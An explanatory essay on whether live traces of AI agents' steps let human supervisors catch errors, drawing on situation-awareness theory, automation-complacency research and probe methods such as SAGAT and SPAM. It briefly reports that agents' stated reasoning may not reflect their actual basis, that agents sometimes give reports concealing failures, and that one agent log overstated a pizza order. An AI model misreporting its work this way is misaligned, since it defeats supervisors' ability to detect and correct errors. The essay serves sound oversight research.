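# Measuring whether live agent traces let supervisors catch errors

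## Agent traces, supervisors and situation awareness

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks. A user might ask it to book a hotel room or fix a program, and the agent does this in steps. Each step is one action, such as a click, a command or a file edit, plus any text that accompanies it. Most agents show a running record of their steps, called a trace.

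The usual argument for showing a trace is that a supervisor can read along and step in when something goes wrong. The supervisor is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's errors, who may be a professional overseer or whoever typed the request. Under Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to detect anomalies. This requirement was scheduled to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

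### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, a browsing agent from Microsoft, has a fairly full trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes its interface, which has two panels. The text panel contains the user's task, the agent's plan, a description of each action, and summaries that replace groups of actions when the user collapses them. The other panel shows the browser live while the agent works, and screenshots that the system takes at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, a "Final Answer" appears with a summary of the process.

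Coding agents leave a different sort of record. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both log every session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4,265 such sessions from 43 developers, lists what the logs contain: the user's messages, the agent's replies, every tool call with its exact arguments, and every result, all with timestamps. The logs also have entries for the model's reasoning, but their text is encrypted. If an agent deletes a file, a supervisor can read its explanation but can't use the log to compare that explanation with the reasoning behind it.

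Both traces mix the agent's statements about its own work with outside evidence, such as a screenshot or test output, and the two can conflict. In a session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran, a participant was using Magentic-UI to order a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two.

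### Live monitoring and after-the-fact review

Live monitoring means following the trace while the agent is still acting and the supervisor can still stop it, whereas after-the-fact review means checking the trace or the result once the agent has finished. A reviewer has the whole record and can work through it at their own pace. Someone monitoring live has to keep up with the agent and judge each step without seeing what comes next, so a step that looks odd may turn out to be a harmless detour. But live monitoring can prevent errors that are hard to reverse. A reviewer can fix a faulty spreadsheet, but may not be able to undo a sent message or a cleared payment.

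Commercial agents combine the two. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, works in a side panel next to the web page. In manual mode, the agent pauses before each action so the user can allow or deny it, according to Anthropic's permissions guide. But the side panel starts in automatic mode. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the agent then works continuously, pauses only when something needs approval, and can carry on in the background and send a notification when it finishes. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a separate automated check compares consequential actions, such as submitting a form, with the user's original request and blocks any that do not match, and the agent still asks before a purchase. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation, review requests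 for confirmation, and check the result and its sources before relying on it.

Under such arrangements, how much users monitor the agent live depends on their patience. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, eight of the twelve people wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review, largely because the agent was slow.

### How much there is to read

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) presents a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once, and cites figures to show why they struggle. According to the paper, one user task produces roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words, and agents write at 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three-quarters of an English word.) The original sources support the general point, but each figure measures something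 narrower than the paper's summary implies.

The figures of 12 actions and 3,200 words per prompt come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. They apply only to sessions where the user showed expert knowledge of the task. The average over all sessions is about 10 actions and 2,400 words per prompt. A typical session has about four prompts, so a whole session comes to very roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words.

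*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. That is the speed of reading to follow a text. Supervisors read to find errors, which is closer to the task in the Minnesota reading test that Brysbaert discusses. The test asked students to mark the one word that did not fit in each of a series of college-level paragraphs. They read 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The table applies both the non-fiction and the Minnesota speeds to Anthropic's word counts.

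| User's expertise | Actions per prompt | Words per prompt | Time at 238 words per minute | Time at 130–154 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 600 | 2.5 minutes | 4–5 minutes |
| All sessions | 10 | 2,400 | 10 minutes | 16–18 minutes |
| Expert | 12 | 3,200 | 13 minutes | 21–25 minutes |

These times are rough, because some of the output is presumably code, which people don't read at the speed of prose. They also rest on averages, which a minority of long requests pulls up. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a request set off 10.8 tool calls on average, close to Anthropic's figure, but the median was 2, and one request in ten set off 30 or more. Requests took a median of 38 seconds and a mean of 4.3 minutes. A supervisor could therefore follow most requests easily, but a minority produce far more than anyone would read closely.

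Zhu and colleagues also report median writing speeds of 33.9 tokens per second for Codex and 46.8 for Claude Code, six to nine times a reader's 5.3. But these speeds include reasoning that nobody can read, which makes up about 41 per cent of all Codex output. They also cover only the time when the model is generating text, and agents spend more than half of each request, on average, waiting for tools. Dividing all the output in the dataset (186.9 million tokens) by all the response time (2,783 hours) gives about 19 tokens per second. If Claude Code hides as large a share of its output as Codex does, the readable part arrives at about 11 tokens per second, or twice reading speed.

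A ratio of two is more manageable than nine, but the text arrives in bursts. Tool calls longer than a minute make up 4 per cent of calls and 85 per cent of tool time, so a supervisor has only a few long pauses in which to catch up. Once Codex begins its visible output, the median speed is 61.3 tokens per second, nearly twelve times the reading rate. The supervisor also needs to check more than the agent's own words, because the median step brings in 875 tokens of fresh input, such as file contents and test results, which may well contain the evidence of a mistake.

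Long and colleagues add that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while people read 20 to 40. Those numbers come from a single blog post, and the claims above don't depend on them. The engineer Osmani also argues from experience, in *Agentic Code Review*, that code review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it, but that they can't read it as fast as agents write it.

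The amount of text also grows as the user makes fewer of the decisions. Anthropic estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a session and about 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when the agent took over both planning and execution. The supervisors with the most to read therefore often know the least, from their own decisions, about what the agent is doing.

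Supervisors could still catch errors by reading only the few words that reveal a mistake, and a good display could put those words where people look. Whether this works depends on what supervisors do once the words appear.

### From evidence to correction

An invented example will help. A traveller tells an agent to book a refundable hotel room. At step 9 the agent picks a rate called "Saver", which the hotel does not refund. At step 20 it will pay. For the trace to save the traveller's money, five things have to happen in order: the evidence is on the screen, the traveller notices it, understands it as an error, acts before step 20, and gets the booking put right. The chance of a good outcome is the product of the chances at each link, given that the earlier ones held:

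P(corrected) = P(on screen) × P(noticed | on screen) × P(understood | noticed) × P(acts in time | understood) × P(put right | acts in time)

If each of the five links held nine times in ten, the traveller would still lose the money about four times in ten, since 0.9⁵ is 0.59. Even if one link were improved until it never failed, a failure in any of the other four would still lose the money.

A supervisor can miss an error through no fault of their own if the trace doesn't show it. For example, the trace might include "selected a room" but leave out the rate. Omissions by the agent are even harder to show, because a list of actions has no entry for an action the agent did not take. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have Magentic-UI collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser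 section, although the section's heading was visible.

Even if the word "Saver" appears, the traveller may miss it because they are reading another line or window. A brighter label might help them notice it. They may also see the word but take it for a discount, and so miss the error. In that case, they need the cancellation terms next to the rate.

Acting in time depends partly on how much time there is and partly on whether the controls work. If we assume ten seconds a step, the traveller has just under two minutes between the choice of rate and the payment. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, a MacStories reviewer found that the agent sometimes asked for a person to take over the browser when the interface had frozen and no one could.

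Even a timely intervention can fail to produce the right result. The traveller types "choose a refundable rate", and the agent picks a refundable room for the wrong night. Recognising that an agent needs help is a separate ability from knowing how to redirect it. Long and colleagues' dashboard improved recognition, but developers did not feel significantly more successful at redirecting the agent.

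### Three levels of situation awareness

Research on the middle of this chain, where the supervisor notices and understands, began long before AI agents. Fighter pilots said "situation awareness" decided air combat, and the engineer Mica Endsley formally defined the term in 1988 as perception of the elements in an environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status in the near future. Researchers have since applied it to air traffic control, nuclear power plants and anaesthesia. In AI safety, "situational awareness" often means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is not the subject here.

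Endsley's three parts are levels, each building on the one before. In the hotel example, the traveller reaches Level 1 by seeing that the agent has chosen the Saver rate. Level 2 is knowing that this rate is non-refundable and so breaks the instruction. Level 3 is foreseeing that the agent will soon make an irreversible payment.

A traveller with Level 2 but not Level 3 may see that the agent has made a mistake and reasonably assume they can fix it at the end, as they would a typing error in a report. They will then lose the money even though they found the error. Supervisors monitoring a live trace therefore need Level 3 to judge how long they can wait before stepping in. The plan is especially useful for this because actions and screenshots can show that the agent chose Saver, but only the plan shows that payment comes next.

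Asking for approval before payment, as Claude in Chrome does, solves part of this problem. It pauses the agent at step 20, so the traveller no longer has to foresee the payment. But it does not give the traveller Level 2 awareness. A traveller who never learned what "Saver" meant has no reason to refuse a request that shows the correct hotel, date and price.

Endsley treated situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it. A supervisor can scroll through an entire trace and still have very little situation awareness. Someone who books hotels for a living might reach all three levels from one glance at the rate, because they know from experience what such a label means and what tends to follow. A trace that is adequate for one supervisor can therefore be useless to another.

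Critics have objected that situation awareness is a circular concept because people explain a mistake by saying that the operator lost it, when their only evidence for the loss is the mistake. This objection is strong when researchers infer awareness from the outcome, but much weaker when they measure it independently, by asking the supervisor questions during the task, and then test whether the answers predict who catches the error. The model also predicts a problem for anyone who relies on traces. Awareness comes partly from being engaged in the work, so when an agent does the work, the supervisor is open to what automation researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

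## What earlier research on automation predicts

People who hand a task to automation gradually lose the skill of doing it, and they lose track of what the automation is doing while it runs. Together, these losses are called the out-of-the-loop problem. In slides from 2000, Endsley's company, SA Technologies, attributed the loss of awareness to poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people get, and passive processing of information. One example was an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the autopilot correctly followed an instruction the pilots did not realise they had given.

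Researchers have studied why people supervising automation miss its errors for more than forty years, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulations of both. Their findings support fairly definite predictions about people who watch AI agents, though some carry over better than others.

### Endsley's theory as a set of claims

Endsley set out the full theory in 1995, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. For people who watch automation, it implies several claims that an experiment could contradict:

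- They know less about the situation than people who do the same task themselves.
- Because they know less, they are slower or less accurate when the automation fails and they have to take over.
- They lose less awareness if they keep part of the decision-making.
- A display that shows what the data mean for the goal, and what will probably happen next, helps them more than the raw data would.

Endsley also held that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not guarantee it. A supervisor can understand an error and still press the wrong button, or misunderstand it and respond correctly by luck, so no single case refutes the theory. The theory would be in doubt if, over many trials, supervisors with high awareness caught no more errors than the rest.

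### The task that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the work they are worst prepared for. Designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operators watch the automation and take over when it fails.

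Taking over is difficult because skill depends on practice. Someone who once ran the plant smoothly but has since only monitored it may overcorrect when they get the controls back. They then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own adjustment. Knowledge of the process also fades, because operators learn how it behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. The first people to monitor automated plants could draw on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would lack.

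Supervisors also need time to understand what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. The user of a browsing agent may be writing an email when they get a request to approve something. Unless they stop to read back through the trace, they will decide based only on what the request contains.

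Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

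Bainbridge concluded that if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even when this is less efficient. Today's coding agents do not meet that condition because they write faster than people read.

The half-hour limit applies less directly to agents, because it comes from displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas a trace may be full of activity and contain only a few errors. The points about skill and the time needed to catch up apply more directly, because they concern the person rather than the display. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a later review that supports them, in which Strauch examined a number of incidents, mainly in aviation, and found the ironies as valid as ever. Flying had nonetheless become safer as people learned more about how to deal with them.

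### When automation makes the decisions

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the theory with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions using stored rules. They compared five arrangements, from least to most automated: the person decided with no help, the person decided after the system made recommendations, the system decided but needed the person's consent, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, and the system acted alone. The researchers then made the system fail, so that people had to decide for themselves.

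People with low awareness made slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. According to the summary in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception (Level 1 awareness) but not their understanding (Level 2). A supervisor with the same gap could know which hotel rate an agent had chosen without realising that the choice broke the instructions.

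Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of low awareness. This is an inference, because the experiment varied who made the decisions, not how people processed information. The experiment also does not show that low awareness caused the slow decisions. Automation could have caused each separately, for instance by slowing decisions because people were out of practice at making them.

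A later experiment found an exception to the claim that automation lowers awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared many ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. While the computer worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but they recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, possibly because people then had more attention left for watching.

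The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a computer does more of the work and as it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. An agent that edits files or fills in forms both selects actions and carries them out.

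This trade-off may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it in studies of licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulators (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). These operators have long training and work in crews. Ordinary users supervising an agent have neither advantage, so the laboratory results may be the better guide for them.

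### Missed failures when automation is reliable

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. An early report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes an experiment on it. In a simple flight simulator, twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any malfunction it detected. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable. If it missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press a key.

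Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, with some having a computer that caught 14 of the 16 in every block and others one that caught 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The computer missed the same number of malfunctions on average for both halves, so they differed only in whether its reliability varied.

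In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with steady automation caught significantly fewer of its misses. The group with changing reliability was catching more than 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the other group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but never caught up with the other group.

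When the computer's reliability stayed constant, people's monitoring did not differ significantly whether it missed two malfunctions per block or seven. In this experiment, at least, the consistency of the computer's performance reduced people's vigilance more than its quality did.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in all. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability no longer mattered. So the participants were able to see the malfunctions, but missed them when they had other tasks because they were looking at something else.

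Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to do something else while the agent ran, the same situation in which complacency appeared. A study in which participants only watch a live trace will probably overestimate how many errors people catch at work.

Agents are better at some tasks than others, but this may not keep supervisors alert, because they may not notice the variation. A supervisor who overlooks most of an agent's mistakes will think it is consistently reliable even when it isn't.

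Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias, which leads people to follow a faulty recommendation or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, also affects both groups and is not prevented by training or instructions. This evidence suggests that a line of text telling users to check the agent's work will do little to help them catch errors.

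Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to give people more errors to catch, because operators would stop trusting it. Bainbridge also cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer was extra work.

### Showing people an agent's reasons

If people lose awareness because they cannot tell what automation is doing, an obvious remedy is to show them. In 2014 the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out what information to show for each of Endsley's three levels. An agent's goals and current actions support Level 1, its reasoning supports Level 2, and its predictions, along with its uncertainty and chances of success, support Level 3. A trace that includes plans, actions and stated reasons has much of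 this information, though it may have little about uncertainty.

Wright and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town with the help of a software agent called RoboLeader. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the route, such as dense fog or heavy traffic. When the convoy came near one, RoboLeader suggested a detour and the participant accepted or rejected it. A commander sometimes sent messages showing that the hazard had cleared and the detour was unnecessary. Participants also had to look for threats on several camera feeds and answer questions from the commander.

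The work was demanding, and three people fell asleep during their sessions and dropped out. Sixty others completed the first experiment, in three groups of 20 that differed only in what RoboLeader's messages contained. Each participant made 18 decisions over three half-hour missions, and RoboLeader was wrong on six of those decisions.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Share accepted |
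|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 54% |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 19% |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 44% |

People accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when the suggestions came with a reason, probably because the reason gave them something to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, but the commander had just reported that the fog was gone, the mistake was obvious.

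Telling people how old the information was undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had predicted that extra information would overload people, and they partly explained the result that way. But the addition was only a few words, such as a note that a report had arrived four hours earlier. Their other explanation, ambiguity, seems more convincing. It is hard to know what to do with a four-hour-old report of fog, and people who were unsure may have deferred to the agent. If so, a short trace can do as much harm as a long one when it raises doubts the supervisor cannot settle.

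In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. The reasons had little effect there, and individual traits such as spatial ability mattered more. Showing the age of the information again seemed to encourage complacency. Reasons may therefore help most when people cannot see the relevant facts. Someone who can watch the agent's browser might gain less from its explanations than someone who has only a text log.

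Participants in these experiments also had an easier job than people monitoring an agent live. RoboLeader prompted them for each decision, and once they acknowledged the request, the simulation paused until they answered. They never had to notice an error on their own and interrupt. Claude in Chrome's manual mode works similarly, but someone supervising an agent that keeps going until stopped does have to notice errors and interrupt.

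*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2024 systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, covers 17 experiments. Transparency tended to help, but the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the display integrated the extra information. The review reports promising effects on situation awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or actively supervised agents. It does not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored agents, which is what many users of live traces do.

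### Whether situation awareness explains anything

The charge that situation awareness is circular is part of a broader criticism of this research. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that terms such as "situation awareness" and "complacency" replace one label with another instead of identifying a mechanism, that no evidence could show them to be wrong, and that researchers apply them too widely. For example, NASA classified aircraft incidents using a definition of complacency that begins with "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", but an investigator who has only a record of what a pilot missed cannot observe self-satisfaction or non-vigilance.

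Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that these concepts are distinct from performance and can be measured separately. They also said that the concepts help with diagnosis, because different problems need different remedies. Suppose two supervisors both let an agent delete the wrong folder. One did not know which folder the agent had selected, while the other knew but could not find the stop button. Their performance is the same, but the first needs a better trace and the second needs a stop button that is easier to find. Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, found that people had also applied the concept of situation awareness to training, error analysis and design.

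That reply covers Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but not every study. Wright and colleagues counted each acceptance of a wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour, so complacency cannot also explain those acceptances. They tried to separate complacency from ordinary mistakes by timing decisions, reasoning that hasty ones show a lack of thought. But the people who saw reasons made the fewest wrong acceptances and also made them fastest, averaging 6.1 seconds against 8.0 for those who saw only the suggestion. The researchers had also told participants that the detour would be at least as safe as the original route, so accepting it was arguably sensible for someone with no other information.

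Endsley responded to different criticisms in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). Critics had described the three levels as a rigid sequence in which people gather data, interpret them and then predict. Endsley answered that people also work in the other direction, using their goals and expectations to decide what to look for and to fill in what they have not seen. Wright and colleagues, though sympathetic to the model, take the stricter view that nobody can reach Level 3 without first reaching Level 1.

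Endsley's version is more realistic, since an experienced programmer may well predict that an agent's change will fail before reading all of it. It is also harder to refute, because a supervisor who understands an error without having seen the evidence no longer counts against the theory.

Dekker has since widened the criticism. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors engineers tend to treat variation in what people do as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. A supervisor who ignores the trace and opens the finished file may depart from the intended procedure and still find the error.

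Neville Stanton and colleagues accept the term "situation awareness" but dispute where awareness is located. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, it belongs to a whole system of people and tools. Each member has some of the information and passes on what others need, so no one has to know everything. Endsley objects that a display can hold information but cannot be aware of anything.

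For agents, the disagreement affects what researchers should measure. When Claude in Chrome's automated check is running, the system as a whole may catch an error in a form even if the user knows nothing about that form. Testing only the user's knowledge would miss this. But a system can also contain all the necessary information without delivering it to anyone who can act. In the pizza order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the browser held the correct contents of the cart, but the participant believed the log. Researchers following Stanton would study why the correct information didn't reach the participant, while those following Endsley would study the participant's false belief.

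### From cockpits to language-model agents

Two papers address whether these ideas still apply when the automation is an AI agent, through argument rather than experiment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents undermine the abilities people need to oversee them. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine what happens to situation awareness within a team when one member is an agent whose plans, outputs and goals can all change.

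The display is the most obvious difference. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants watched four gauges, and a malfunction moved a pointer off centre, so a glance was enough for both Level 1 and Level 2. An agent's trace is mostly open-ended text, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's outputs often have no single correct answer to check against. A step described as "simplified the login code" could be an improvement or a security hole. The supervisor has to read the step, and perhaps the code as well, to know whether anything is wrong. Divided attention therefore does more harm here than in the flight simulator, so the results on complacency may understate the problem.

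Agents also lack a fixed set of normal states. Bainbridge proposed alarms for rare failures, but an alarm needs a normal range. Designers can set alarms for some events, such as a payment above a limit or a failed test, but they can't define a normal range for an agent's choice of approach. Lou and colleagues add that an agent may revise its plan midway, and may change between sessions when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. In Endsley's theory, experience lets people understand a situation from a few cues, but a user's experience with an agent can go out of date when the agent changes. For example, an agent that always asked before deleting files may no longer do so after an update.

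Lou and colleagues also warn that a person can lose effective oversight of an agent even while the two share an understanding of the situation. A user might agree with each small change to a research plan and end up with a report on a different question. Probes about the current step would show that the user understood it very well, so researchers would have to ask how that step relates to the original request to detect the drift.

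The results on agent reasoning are the hardest to apply to language-model agents. RoboLeader was a scripted simulation, and the reason it displayed was the actual basis for its suggestion. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes give reports that conceal failures. A plausible but false reason could make a supervisor more willing to accept a bad step, the opposite of what happened in Wright and colleagues' first experiment.

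That danger is smaller when the supervisor can check the reason against outside evidence. RoboLeader's reasons probably helped because people could compare them with the commander's messages. Similarly, a user can check "the old file was empty" by opening the file, even if that wasn't why the agent deleted it, but has no such way to check "this was the cleanest approach." If this is right, a trace will help most when its reasons make factual claims that the supervisor can easily check.

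Mitchell and colleagues' main argument extends Bainbridge's. Agents take over the work that people would have learned to judge by doing, so supervisors' skills decay. Supervisors also get so many approval requests that they stop reading them closely and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Since developers may train models on users' feedback, careless approvals could shape later agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of overseers, and regular practice at the underlying work.

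Each step is plausible, and Bainbridge would have predicted the decline in skill. But much of the cited evidence comes from people using AI to write or to get answers, and from users' own accounts of supervising agents. Someone who thinks less hard when writing an essay with a chatbot is not necessarily worse at spotting an agent's mistakes. To show that supervisors get worse at this, researchers would have to follow them over months and test them repeatedly on errors whose locations the researchers know.

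In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that an operator's presence does not guarantee oversight. They identified four areas in which agents strain the assumptions behind existing tests, including whether people can supervise an agent, but assessed methods only for the other three. They explained that supervision depends on the operator and the system together, and that evidence about it has to come from studies with human participants.

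## Measuring what a supervisor knows

Counting the errors that supervisors catch does not explain why they miss others. A traveller supervising an agent that books hotels might miss an error because they never saw the rate, misunderstood it or expected more time before the agent paid. Researchers have to find out what the traveller knew while the agent was still working to tell which of these happened.

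*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews, which together cover more than 477 studies, and counted 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Most of the tools had little evidence behind them. The best-supported ones use probes, questions that researchers ask during a task and whose answers they can check. The two main probe methods, SAGAT and SPAM, differ in whether people can see the display while they answer. In SART, a method that takes less effort to run, people rate their own awareness.

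### Freezing the task

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. To use it with people who supervise an agent, a researcher would:

1. Analyse the supervisor's goals, usually with the help of people who know the job well. Each goal breaks down into decisions, and each decision into the facts it requires. The traveller wants a refundable room, so they must decide whether to stop the agent before it pays. For that they need to know the rate, its cancellation terms and when the payment will happen.
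2. Write a bank of probes about those facts, covering perception (Level 1), comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3).
3. Freeze the task at moments the supervisor can't predict, so that they can't prepare.
4. Hide the display and ask a selection of the probes.
5. Restore the display, let the task continue, and later score the answers against a record of what was true at the freeze.

Moens and colleagues list the published rules for this procedure. Researchers should give people three to five practice trials, wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, leave three to six minutes between freezes, and use at least two or three freezes per session. A freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 probes, which leaves 8 to 12 seconds for each answer.

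These rules suit a flight simulator better than a typical agent task. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions took 38 seconds, so most requests would end before the first permitted freeze. Even the hotel booking takes only 200 seconds at ten seconds a step, and after three minutes the agent is two steps from paying. To follow them, a researcher would have to run several tasks back to back and treat them as one session.

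Researchers should also take the answer key from the website, the files or the test results, not from the agent's description of its own work. In the pizza order that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, a participant who gave the item count from the agent's log would have recalled the trace perfectly but been wrong about the cart.

### Six probes for the hotel booking

Suppose the traveller asked for a refundable room on certain dates and below a certain price. The agent got the dates and price right but chose the Saver rate, which is non-refundable. The booking is one of several tasks in a session. The researcher freezes the session after step 12, while the agent is filling in the guest's details. The agent will pay at step 20 without asking.

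| Level | Probe | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which rate has the agent selected? | Flexible; Saver; Member; none yet | Saver |
| 1 | What is the agent doing now? | Comparing hotels; choosing dates; entering guest details; paying | Entering guest details |
| 2 | If you cancelled the day after paying, how much would you get back? | Everything; all but one night; half; nothing | Nothing |
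| 2 | Which of your requirements does this booking fail to meet? | Dates; price; refund; none | Refund |
| 3 | If you do nothing, which of these will the agent do first? | Ask you to confirm the rate; pay; check another hotel; stop and report | Pay |
| 3 | How much longer can you wait and still change the rate at no cost? | Under 30 seconds; one to two minutes; five to ten minutes; until the day before the stay | One to two minutes |

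Each correct answer earns one point, and the researcher reports a separate score out of two for each level. Moens and colleagues advise against adding the levels together. Two imaginary travellers, Ana and Ben, would both total three points despite misunderstanding different things. Ana has followed the agent closely and gets both Level 1 probes right, but she thinks "Saver" is a discount and gets both Level 2 probes wrong. She gets one point at Level 3 because she knows that payment comes next but believes she can cancel until the day before the stay. Ben knows that the rate is non-refundable and gets both Level 2 points. He has lost track of what the agent is doing now, so he gets only one point at Level 1, and he gets none at Level 3 because he expects the agent to ask before paying.

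Ana and Ben both score three out of six, but Ana needs to see the cancellation terms beside the rate, while Ben needs to see the rest of the plan. The total score would hide this difference, which is what the researcher wanted to learn.

Six probes provide little information about any one person, because someone guessing blindly has a 44 per cent chance of getting at least one of the two answers at a given level right. Researchers need many freezes and many participants to get meaningful averages. A real study would also need more probes per freeze, including some about correct parts of the booking, because the questions would reveal the error if they all concerned the refund.

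Level 3 is also difficult to measure because an agent may depart from its plan. A supervisor who predicts that the agent will make a payment has made a good forecast even if the website then crashes. Researchers can handle this by replaying a recorded run, in which they know what comes next, and by asking experts beforehand what someone with full knowledge would expect when the replay freezes.

Researchers score SAGAT answers objectively but use their own judgment to choose the probes. A researcher who asks only about facts that a new display highlights will probably find that the display improves awareness. Moens and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers always publish their probes.

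### Asking while the display is visible

The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in the 1990s. Researchers ask people questions while the task keeps running and the display stays in view, and they measure the speed and accuracy of the answers.

In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) questioned 12 experienced air traffic controllers while they worked in a simulator. A phone rang at the controller's position, and the controller picked up when they had a moment. An experimenter read out a question, such as which of two aircraft was lower, then timed how long the controller took to answer. Controllers took almost ten seconds to pick up and another four to answer.

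The ready signal gives SPAM two measurements. The time before a person accepts the question indicates how busy they are, and the time they then take to answer indicates their awareness. In the hotel example, the traveller might see a message asking whether they are ready for a question. They click "yes", read "Can you get a refund on this room?" and answer with the trace and browser still in front of them. A correct answer after one second suggests that they already knew, while taking fifteen seconds suggests that they had to look for the answer.

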